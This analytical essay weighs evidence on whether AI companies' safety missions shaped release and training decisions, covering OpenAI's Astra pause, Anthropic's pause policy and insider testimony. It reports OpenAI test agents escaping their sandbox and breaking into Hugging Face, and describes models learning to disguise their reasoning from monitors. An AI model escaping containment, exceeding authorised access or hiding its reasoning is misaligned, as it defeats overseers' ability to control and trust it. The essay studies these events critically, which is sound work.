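| Release | Rule written beforehand? | Cost of restraint | Would a purely commercial company have done the same? | Forced by law, an incident or publicity? | What could outsiders see? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
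| GPT-4, 2023 | No published rule | Several months, partly spent on the product | Some of it | No | Dates and a system card |
| GPT-4 in Bing in India, 2022 | Yes, but Microsoft did not follow it | Small | Yes | No | Nothing until 2024 |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Yes, with no minimum time for tests | A later launch | Yes | No, but Google's event was a day away | Staff accounts, then a late system card |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Yes, though Anthropic had just relaxed part of it | Moderate computing costs and some blocked requests | Perhaps, but probably later | No | A detailed report |
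| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Yes, but Google followed it late | Small | Yes | No | A model card after three weeks |
| Grok 4, 2025 | Yes, but xAI followed it late | Small | Yes | An incident the day before did not delay it | A model card after six weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | No | Lost sales, reduced by the server shortage | It might have limited access, but to different customers | No sign of it | A system card and leaked drafts |
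| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Only a general condition | Blocked requests and reassigned staff | Some of the safeguards | Yes, for the changes after 12 June | Company posts and some outside testing |
| Muse Spark, 2026 | Only a vague promise | Some goodwill among developers | Yes | No | The closed weights, but not the reason for them |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2026 | None known | Lower hacking scores, with coding largely intact | Possibly | Pressure from governments, but no known order | Company scores and open weights |

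Opus 4 and Mythos are the strongest evidence of a mission's influence. A written rule led to stricter safeguards for Opus 4 after an uncertain test result, and executives went further than their framework required with Mythos. Both cases come from one company, so they are a poor basis for generalizing about safety missions.

### The models nobody saw

Every model in the table eventually became available to someone outside the company. If a safety team persuades executives to drop a model entirely, the company may never publish a system card, and journalists may have no reason to ask about it. The table therefore leaves out the decisions in which a company's mission might have had its largest effect.

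Quiet cancellations could hide large differences between companies. Suppose two companies each finish 20 models. The first quietly cancels four for safety reasons, restricts two and releases 14 normally. The second cancels none, restricts two and releases 18 normally. Outsiders would see restrictions on two of the first company's 16 released models (12.5 percent) and two of the second's 20 (10 percent). They would not see that the first company held back or restricted 30 percent of the models it finished, compared with 10 percent at the second.

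At least one decision to hold back a model stayed private for months. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It disclosed this only in March 2023, after ChatGPT had shown how many people wanted such a product. Anthropic may have given up an early lead with consumers, which would be one of the larger known sacrifices a company has made by holding back a model. But nobody knew in 2022 how large the market would be, so Anthropic may not have expected to lose much.

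Developers delay or abandon models for many reasons unrelated to safety, such as disappointing performance or high running costs, so it would be a mistake to assume that they have secretly held back many models for safety. In 2025, for example, Meta delayed the largest of its Llama 4 models after engineers reportedly struggled to improve it enough. A company could later describe a failed product as a cautious decision, and outsiders would find this hard to disprove.

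Publicity also distorts the sample in the other direction. Companies have an incentive to announce restraint that makes them look good and to keep quiet about a review they skipped. Microsoft's tests in India stayed hidden longer than Anthropic's first Claude did. Companies have probably broken other rules that no former employee has mentioned.

Developers could partly remedy this by publishing system cards for models that they do not put on general sale. Anthropic first did so with Mythos, and the card let outsiders examine a decision that they would otherwise have known mainly from a leak. If developers published a card for every highly capable model they finished, including the ones they dropped, a cancellation would at least leave a dated record of the test results. There would still be no such record for models that a company decided not to train.

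## Scaling decisions: when companies paused, slowed or continued training

Stopping a training run usually costs a company more than holding back a finished model. Anthropic still had Mythos after withholding it from the public, and nine weeks later it began selling a restricted version of its next model. A company that pauses training has nothing new to sell when the pause ends, while its rivals have kept training. It has often agreed years earlier to pay for the chips, whether or not it uses them. Because no product appears or disappears, outsiders mostly learn of a pause from the company that wants credit for it.

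Even invited outsiders can publish only part of what they see. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers little evidence with which to check METR's conclusions.

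No large developer announced that it would comply with the Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023. Elon Musk signed the letter in the same month that he incorporated xAI. But Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time, so OpenAI may have done roughly what the letter asked without agreeing to it. Outsiders could not have distinguished a pause for safety from an ordinary gap between models.

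### OpenAI stops and restarts training

The best-documented pause so far is OpenAI's in the summer of 2026. That July, OpenAI models left a test environment on their own and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* that OpenAI's test agents had escaped at least three times in three weeks, with safeguards deliberately lowered for the tests.

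OpenAI first stopped work on its research clusters in which a frontier model could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It fairly quickly restored a restricted way of running code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. For two weeks, it also halted reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, including some training for its next model, Astra. It used the time to isolate its training environments and extend its monitoring. OpenAI acknowledged that it had previously monitored the runs it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model used tools.

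Astra was not involved in the break-in, but its test results raised a separate problem. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra for cyberattacks under its Preparedness Framework. It had reached that conclusion the night before. A model is rated Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High.

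OpenAI then paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and let the rest continue. On 18 August it said that a significant number of jobs were still waiting and that it was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold while it ran smaller ones to see how the models behaved.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and four days later confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 percent on a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because the answers might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI made a second test from 20 newer flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI nonetheless judged its safeguards good enough for release, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to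 the most advanced hacking abilities. It declined to give a release date, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), but released the model soon afterwards as GPT-6 Astra.

| What OpenAI stopped | Reason it gave | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs with code execution or internet tools | The break-in | In stages, some of them quickly |
| Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | The break-in and, in the August account, Astra's early results | After two weeks |
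| Astra work below the new security standard | The possible Critical rating | Job by job; many still waiting on 18 August |
| The largest reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | Higher standards for safety and security in training | 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental runs | The same | Still on hold on 1 September |

### Did the framework or the break-in cause the slowdown?

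On a favourable reading, a written rule worked. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, long before any of its models came near the Critical level, and a test result later triggered its rule on safeguards during development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework, and Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was proud the company was "erring on the side of caution". The slowdown came while OpenAI was reorganising the team that runs these tests.

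On the other reading, OpenAI had to stop because its models had just attacked another company. There is good support for this reading. On 18 August OpenAI gave both the break-in and Astra's early results as reasons for slowing down, but its 1 September account links the two-week halt only to the break-in. It had not rated any model Critical before Astra, so its rule for Critical models did not cover the ones that got into Hugging Face, although they turned out to need much better containment. OpenAI more or less conceded this gap on 18 August, when it said it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework.

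In one earlier case, the framework operated without a break-in. In June 2025, as OpenAI's models approached the High level for biology, the company described stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts, but not a halt to training. The comparison is imperfect because High is a lower level than Critical, but it suggests that the framework alone tends to produce extra safeguards and that it took an incident to stop the runs.

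OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure, so the effect of the hold is hard to estimate. Fortune (2026), citing another OpenAI post, reported that the number of experiments per researcher in mid-August was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. At the time, the largest run was on hold and many other jobs were waiting. The hold could still have hurt research, since small experiments may be poor substitutes for a large run, but research at OpenAI clearly didn't stop.

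A purely commercial company would almost certainly have made the two-week halt too, because a company whose models are breaking into other people's computers faces lawsuits and lost customers. If 95 percent of sincere developers and 90 percent of purely commercial ones would have stopped, an observer who initially saw a 50 percent chance that the company was sincere should raise it only to 51 percent. The longer hold on the largest run is better evidence. If 60 percent of sincere developers and only 30 percent of commercial ones would have kept it on hold, the same observer should move from 50 to 67 percent. These percentages are guesses, but I doubt that anyone could defend a set that made the two-week halt strong evidence of a mission.

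Meta disclosed in early August that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system after a testing company made a mistake. Meta's response would be a useful comparison, but outsiders don't know what the company then did with its training runs.

OpenAI would have had trouble carrying on as usual even without a framework. Members of Congress were promoting an AI "kill switch" bill, and in late July more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers had signed an open letter on pacing AI development, quoted in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

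OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing dated accounts within days or weeks and for naming the kinds of work it had stopped, but outsiders can't confirm any of it. The company called the largest run "planned" on 18 August and wrote on 1 September that it had "restarted" the run, so readers can't tell how far the run had got or how much time it lost.

The break-in probably explains the two-week halt, and the framework explains most of the restrictions on Astra. Neither fully explains why OpenAI held back the training of later versions until 28 August. That delay looks most like a choice, though OpenAI made it under public scrutiny, weeks after a serious failure. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the slowdown as possibly the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns, so there is little to compare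 it with.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic once had a firmer rule about training than OpenAI did. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety procedures fell behind. The 2025 version specified that if a model in training became capable enough to need Level 3 security, Anthropic had to stop training it until that security was in place.

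Anthropic could already lower its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The rationale was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the risk. If it lowered them, it would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the American government to regulate.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general promise to stop development unilaterally. The revised policy separates the company's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, and several of the strictest safeguards are now among the recommendations. Anthropic still says it would delay development in some circumstances, mainly if it leads the field and considers the risk of catastrophe significant.

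Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that month that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers pause and others don't, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the best models. It had practical reasons too, since it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, and a company probably couldn't reach the highest level of security without government help.

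Chris Painter of METR found the change understandable but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment causes alarm. A more basic objection is that a promise to pause matters most when rivals keep going, because that is when an insincere company would refuse. Anthropic removed the promise for that case, so it lost most of its value as evidence of sincerity. The new condition is also easy to escape, since a company can nearly always find some measure on which it isn't ahead.

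If a company expects to break a promise under pressure, it is better to withdraw it openly beforehand. Anthropic also gave up less than the headlines implied, because its old promise already had an exception for reckless competitors.

Later that year, Anthropic's executives chose to slow down, although, as with Mythos, no fixed rule required that much restraint. In September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer and that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, though progress "will still seem fast". In November, he disclosed a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the company's next model.

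The timing fits the revised policy quite well because Anthropic was ahead by then. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) distrusts Anthropic's call for a slower race because the company was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. He also objects to letting the industry police itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. A leader loses less from a short delay than a company trying to catch up, and it gains if everyone else slows down too. But Amodei also proposed regulation that would bind Anthropic, and a leader that cared only about winning could have kept training.

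Six weeks without pretraining is also a mild form of restraint, because work on existing models can continue. Amodei and others call this approach "pacing". In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) describes pacing as choosing a speed that security and institutions can cope with. He thinks a pause, by contrast, risks halting progress only to resume it later from a worse position. He concedes that nobody yet knows what pacing would mean in practice.

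### Pachocki's case for conditional slowing

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), gives the most detailed argument from inside a developer for making further scaling conditional on safety. He writes that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. A model can behave well in training and then fail to apply its values in situations it never met there. For instance, the agents that broke into Hugging Face followed a rule against manipulating people but ignored the spirit of other things they had been taught.

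Since nobody has a good theory of when this will happen, developers have to watch what models do. OpenAI has relied mainly on reading their written reasoning. Pachocki reports that this is becoming less dependable, for three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, and that can teach a model to disguise the reasoning as well.
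- Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- Better pretraining lets them do more without writing anything out.

He concludes that no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared standards exist, and he wants governments, international bodies or outside auditors to enforce those standards. He writes that OpenAI will unilaterally hold back further scaling if it needs to.

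Pachocki also explains why OpenAI is unlikely to hold back for long. The company directs its research towards self-improving AI because he thinks this is the only way to stay at the frontier, but he says this does not make a great acceleration the right choice for researchers collectively. This is the logic of the race model. A company that reasons this way can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still work on the technology it most wants to slow.

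He thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is defence. On this argument, other people's AI systems will break into computers, help make pathogens or pursue their own goals. Defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents in real time, so somebody responsible has to build it.

This argument is serious because a model that finds unknown flaws, like Astra, can help repair them. But it justifies less training than it seems to. Pachocki describes a narrow window for using the best *available* models to tighten security, which depends more on getting existing models to defenders than on training the next one. The defensive model also has to be aligned, so the argument weakens when alignment falls behind.

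Lifland and colleagues add that American progress also helps potential attackers. If American companies slow down, Chinese developers have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. How much this matters depends on how much attackers rely on copying frontier models and algorithms. If they can catch up without copying, defenders do lose their lead during a pause.

Pachocki warns against using defence as an excuse for recklessness, but he doesn't say how much defence would be enough. Without that limit, a company could cite the need for defence to justify every new model, because each model makes the next round of attacks worse.

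### Limits based on pretraining loss

In November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed a more concrete way to slow down, based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, and developers average this over a large body of text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50 percent would have a loss of 0.69, using natural logarithms.

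*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes at length a passage in which Pachocki says he expects further transformative abilities when OpenAI's models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. He wants developers to agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they can do something specific, such as monitor models with a method that replaces reading their written reasoning. He published OpenAI's own loss figures to start this process, even though doing so helps competitors.

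*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss on OpenAI's test data fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year. Reducing loss from 0.7 to 0.68 would take a developer eleven months at the earlier rate but less than seven weeks at the later one, which leaves little time to negotiate a limit.

Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. He agreed on the aim, writing that uncertainty about alignment means developers "must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss, partly because loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the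 same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. According to Lorica, Anthropic fears that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they would use the delay to find better ways to train.

Both objections also apply to Anthropic's six-week delay. If its researchers spent those weeks on reinforcement learning and better algorithms, the next pretraining run could make up much of the lost time.

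Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90, but the first divides it into 100 tokens and the second into 130. Their average losses are 0.9 and 0.69, so the second model seems to have reached Pachocki's danger zone even though it predicts no better than the first. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would fix most of this.

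Deliberate cheating would be harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of an otherwise excellent model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, so it would pass any limit on perplexity. Auditors would catch that trick, but there are subtler versions. Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies could store up advances during a slowdown, which someone could steal or which could cause a sudden jump when the limit ends. They still support the proposal because it would delay dangerous capabilities for a while and could develop into a better standard.

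The exchange already helps somewhat in judging the companies' sincerity. Each published data that it would normally have kept from the other, which is a bigger concession than another essay about caution. Neither has yet accepted a limit that would stop a particular training run.

### What the spending does and doesn't imply

Meanwhile, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count cited in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. Fortune's October article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* puts 2026 capital budgets at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta.

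Spending on this scale doesn't quite show that a company would never pause. The $3 trillion covers energy, buildings and leases of up to 30 years, as well as some items unrelated to AI. Amazon and Oracle mostly rent computing to others. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the five companies, though both depend on data centres that companies like these build.

A company can use chips for other work when they aren't training a new model. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) describe a hypothetical developer that uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research and 19 percent to serve customers. In their slower scenario, capabilities research falls to 19 percent and the share for customers rises to 51 percent, so the company could still pay its bills. Safety research and safeguards also get more compute. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities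 research from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI by about a year.

Total spending is also a poor guide to the size of training runs. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates have usually been too high. A company could therefore cancel a frontier run and still need nearly all of its data centres.

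Spending on compute creates a need for revenue. Suppose a developer owes $40 billion a year for compute and reserves a tenth of it for a training run that it then postpones for three months. If the chips stand idle, the developer wastes $1 billion. If it can rent them out or use them to serve more customers, it wastes almost nothing. In both cases it may lose far more if customers move to a rival's better model, and it can't cut its compute payments to match the lost revenue. The building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, so even very rich companies have less room to wait than they did.

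Long compute contracts work against a company's promises to pause, because they make a long pause more expensive, and executives know this when they sign. The contracts don't prove that the promises are insincere, since a company that expects to need compute for safety research and customers would sign them too. A developer that wanted to keep the option of pausing could pay extra for the right to postpone deliveries or sublet capacity, and could publish those terms. That would be a fairly good signal that its promise is sincere, because the right is worth most to a company that thinks it may really pause.

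The 2026 pauses were too short to test any of this. OpenAI held back its largest training run for only weeks, and Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks, while the contracts for the computers last for years.

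## What insiders have said, in public and under oath

Employees and directors can see things that outsiders can't, such as who asked for a delay and who refused. Their accounts are often the only evidence about a decision that left no product or published document. But insiders usually speak after leaving, sometimes after losing an argument or joining a competitor. Most of the detailed accounts concern OpenAI, so they are a poor basis for comparing companies.

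### Leike's resignation and the cost of speaking

When Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote on X that he had disagreed with its leaders about core priorities for quite some time. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, quotes his best-known accusation, that OpenAI had let safety culture and processes "take a back seat to shiny products". Altman replied that Leike was right and the company had a lot more to do. Leike knew how executives treated his team, but he named no model that OpenAI had released against his advice, so his statement is better evidence about the company's priorities than about any particular release.

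It was also unusual for someone leaving OpenAI to speak so openly. That month, Vox reported that the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it or reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said that he had not known about the clause on shares, that it embarrassed him, and that OpenAI had never used it. Within days the company told former employees it would not hold them to the promise.

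Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who later counted OpenAI's remaining safety staff, had refused to sign the agreement when he still expected that refusing would cost him most of his family's wealth. Few people would give up that much money to be free to make criticisms they didn't believe, so his refusal shows that he was sincere, though not that he was right. The agreements also make it hard to interpret the silence of other former employees before May 2024, because they may have had no complaints or may just have signed.

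*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit in one week of February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who had led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, including inside the company. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to test advertisements in ChatGPT. Neither accused their employer of ignoring a test result. Sharma's letter is still relevant because Anthropic's releases are the best evidence that a mission can change decisions, and he had watched the company from the inside.

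An engineer who now heads an AI safety think tank has sued xAI, alleging that the company illegally fired him after he raised safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). This is his side's claim, but xAI can challenge it in court.

### Musk takes OpenAI to court

Many more insiders went on the record in *Musk v. OpenAI*. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves. He sued in 2024, and the trial ran in Oakland from late April to mid-May 2026.

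Witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution, so they have more reason to tell the truth than someone writing a blog post. But they mostly answer the questions lawyers ask, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers kept those questions narrow. Jamaica Gleaner's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) quotes her telling the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence."

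Musk had an interest in the outcome because his company, xAI, competes with OpenAI. He testified that a for-profit AI company creates a safety risk and, when pressed, agreed that xAI has the same risk, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. OpenAI's lawyer then asked about its "safety card", an informal name for a system card. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that Musk replied, "Why would it be a card?" OpenAI's former employees and directors were much better placed to describe how the company made decisions.

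### Campbell on the shift to products

Rosie Campbell joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on its AGI Readiness team until the company closed it. In testimony quoted in *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said that people commonly talked about AGI and safety when she arrived, but that "over time it became more like a product-focused organization".

Campbell's team had worried, among other things, that a few companies would gain too much power through AI. When the team closed, OpenAI let her look for another job inside the company, but she found none where she could continue this work, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. About half the team left. Campbell thought OpenAI would find it difficult to achieve its mission without such work.

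Under cross-examination, she acknowledged that OpenAI probably needed significant funding. She also accepted that commercial products required a lot of compute, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Much of the dispute over OpenAI depends on that point. Selling products to pay for the most advanced models can serve the mission if the mission requires OpenAI to build those models itself. But if OpenAI could instead do research, advise governments or help a more careful developer, it needs revenue partly because it chose to compete.

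Campbell made two other statements that helped OpenAI. She said she had signed the employees' letter demanding Altman's return in November 2023 because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. She also said xAI's approach to safety was probably worse than OpenAI's, though this was speculation. Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness, so she had little reason to say this unless she believed it. But both statements only compare OpenAI with other companies, and it could be more careful than they are while still falling short of its promises.

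### What the board knew

OpenAI relied on its nonprofit board to put the mission ahead of profit. Tasha McCauley, a director from 2018 to 2023, testified that the structure was meant to resist pressure from investors but worked only if executives kept the board informed. She had developed "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". According to The New Yorker, she first heard about Microsoft's unreviewed tests of GPT-4 in India from an employee, not from Altman.

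Helen Toner, another former director, testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. Lopatto (2026) reports that Toner wasn't surprised; she was used to the board not knowing much and had concluded that Altman was not motivated to help it oversee the company. The Daily Journal describes the episode as part of a broader pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight in her account.

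Shivon Zilis, who was also on the board at the time, said the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication before the launch, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so her account alone would be weak evidence. But Toner, who has no such tie to Musk, agrees with her.

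A fairly innocent explanation for not telling the board about ChatGPT is that few people at OpenAI expected it to become so popular. The company introduced it in November 2022 as a research preview, using a type of model it already offered to developers. But directors can't weigh a release against the mission if nobody tells them about it, and if they hear only about launches the company already considers important, they can't catch the ones the company has misjudged.

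Toner's view of OpenAI's safety testing was more mixed. She compared building AI models to alchemy because there is no clear-cut way to test whether one is safe. She also said the methods of OpenAI's internal safety board had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

### Murati's complaint

Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, was concerned that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, which created chaos and set executives against each other. She did not present her quarrel with him mainly as a disagreement about safety. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that she blamed Musk for the chaos, but the fuller account in the Khaleej Times is more plausible, because it quotes her naming Altman and because she joined OpenAI in the year that Musk left its board.

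One of her examples did involve a safety procedure. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Altman incorrectly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she thought Altman had been telling the truth, she said no. This is the most specific claim in the testimony about an executive getting around a safety rule.

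Musk's lawyers made a similar allegation about GPT-4 Turbo. They asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom they were paying $1,500 an hour, about it. Assuming the allegation was true, he said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

Murati nonetheless wanted Altman to remain chief executive. She pressed the directors to justify firing him and feared that OpenAI would fall apart without him. Like Campbell, she thought removing him could do more harm than keeping him. She now runs a competing start-up, so she has a reason to criticise OpenAI but no obvious reason to say she had wanted Altman to stay.

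### OpenAI's answers and the verdict

Altman testified that he had not tried to deceive the board and that he felt bad about what he called misunderstandings. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he replied, "I believe so." He defended the for-profit structure as the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. He also said that if OpenAI decided not to commercialise some research for safety reasons, Microsoft would not get to commercialise it either. That would remove one obstacle to holding a model back, but it does not show that OpenAI has ever held one back for safety reasons.

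Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist on OpenAI's board, gave the most direct defence of the company. He said it had "not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety", and that about 200 people there worked on safety. Kokotajlo's much lower count covered only AGI safety, while Kolter's included people who build product guardrails and investigate misuse. Kolter joined the board in August 2024, after the events that Toner, McCauley and Murati described, so his account and theirs could both be accurate.

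OpenAI's other witnesses mostly tried to show that Musk was not committed to safety. Joshua Achiam recalled telling Musk at a 2018 staff meeting that his plan to race towards AGI was reckless, after which Musk called him a jackass. Colleagues gave Achiam a trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety". The story suggests that staff took safety seriously then, but it is eight years old, and Achiam has a stake in OpenAI worth more than $50 million.

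Brockman testified that the mission had always been his first goal. Musk's lawyers responded with Brockman's private journal from 2017, in which he had written that a for-profit OpenAI might make him a billionaire. By 2026, his stake was worth about $30 billion. The journal entry is useful evidence because he didn't write it for a jury. But wanting to be rich doesn't rule out caring about the mission, and the entry doesn't show which mattered more to him when the two conflicted.

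On 18 May, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had filed his lawsuit too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal.

The jury did not have to decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, because it found that Musk had sued too late. Even a ruling on the merits would not have settled whether OpenAI was safe, since Musk's claims were about how charitable assets were used and who profited from them.

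### The memos in The New Yorker

A month before the testimony, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described two sets of internal documents in a New Yorker article that thezvi quotes at length. Ilya Sutskever had compiled about 70 pages of Slack messages and other material for his fellow directors before they fired Altman in 2023. Dario Amodei had kept notes on his dealings with Altman before leaving OpenAI in 2020. Farrow and Marantz found many alleged deceptions in the documents, each of which might seem minor alone, but no single decisive proof. Sutskever concluded that such behaviour "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI".

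According to Amodei's notes, he gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands while OpenAI was negotiating Microsoft's first investment. His top demand was to keep the Charter's merge-and-assist clause, and Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. Altman denied that it was there until Amodei read it aloud. Altman says he does not remember this.

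If Amodei's account is accurate, OpenAI gave an investor a veto over one of its firmest safety promises. Amodei now runs OpenAI's main competitor, but he wrote the notes years before the trial, and the contract would show whether the provision existed.

According to the article, a Superalignment researcher also said that most of the compute the team did get was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained, Murati reportedly told him to stop pressing because the compute commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it kept the better hardware for products. Leike called the creation of the team "a pretty effective retention tool", which fits the critics' claim that safety pledges help companies keep staff.

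OpenAI's leaders once discussed raising money by making governments compete to fund the company. They dropped the idea after several employees talked about quitting, according to Farrow and Marantz, although Brockman says he was never serious about it. Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy at the time, thought Altman was more concerned about losing staff than about provoking a war. Some early employees had taken large pay cuts because they believed in the mission. A company that recruits such people may have to consider the mission even when its executives would rather not.

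Thezvi, a harsh critic of Altman, found the article mostly fair but thought it sometimes framed events to look suspicious. OpenAI's March 2024 summary of an inquiry by the law firm WilmerHale attributed Altman's 2023 firing to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, which is close to Murati's version. The firm's full findings are not public, and some employees told The New Yorker that this shocked them.

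### Three dismissals and a resignation

By 1 October 2026, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. The company said they had gone outside its procedures for sensitive information, "breaking the trust essential to our work" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly given the information to an outside AI safety organisation. *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports only that some material may have gone to such a group.

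What the dismissals show about OpenAI depends on what the researchers shared. Almost any developer would fire an employee who leaked a valuable training method. But if the researchers shared evidence that a model was more dangerous than OpenAI admitted, the company punished them for giving a warning. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*, connects the case to independent testing, which is difficult if outsiders cannot see confidential material. Even if OpenAI was justified, other researchers may now be more reluctant to talk to outside testers.

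David Robinson's resignation became public in the same week, but TechCrunch reported no connection between the two events, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Robinson says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches. He argued in an essay in The Atlantic that OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and then improves its guardrails, an approach that "guarantees periodic failures". He said the failures are growing as the systems become more capable, and pointed to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures.

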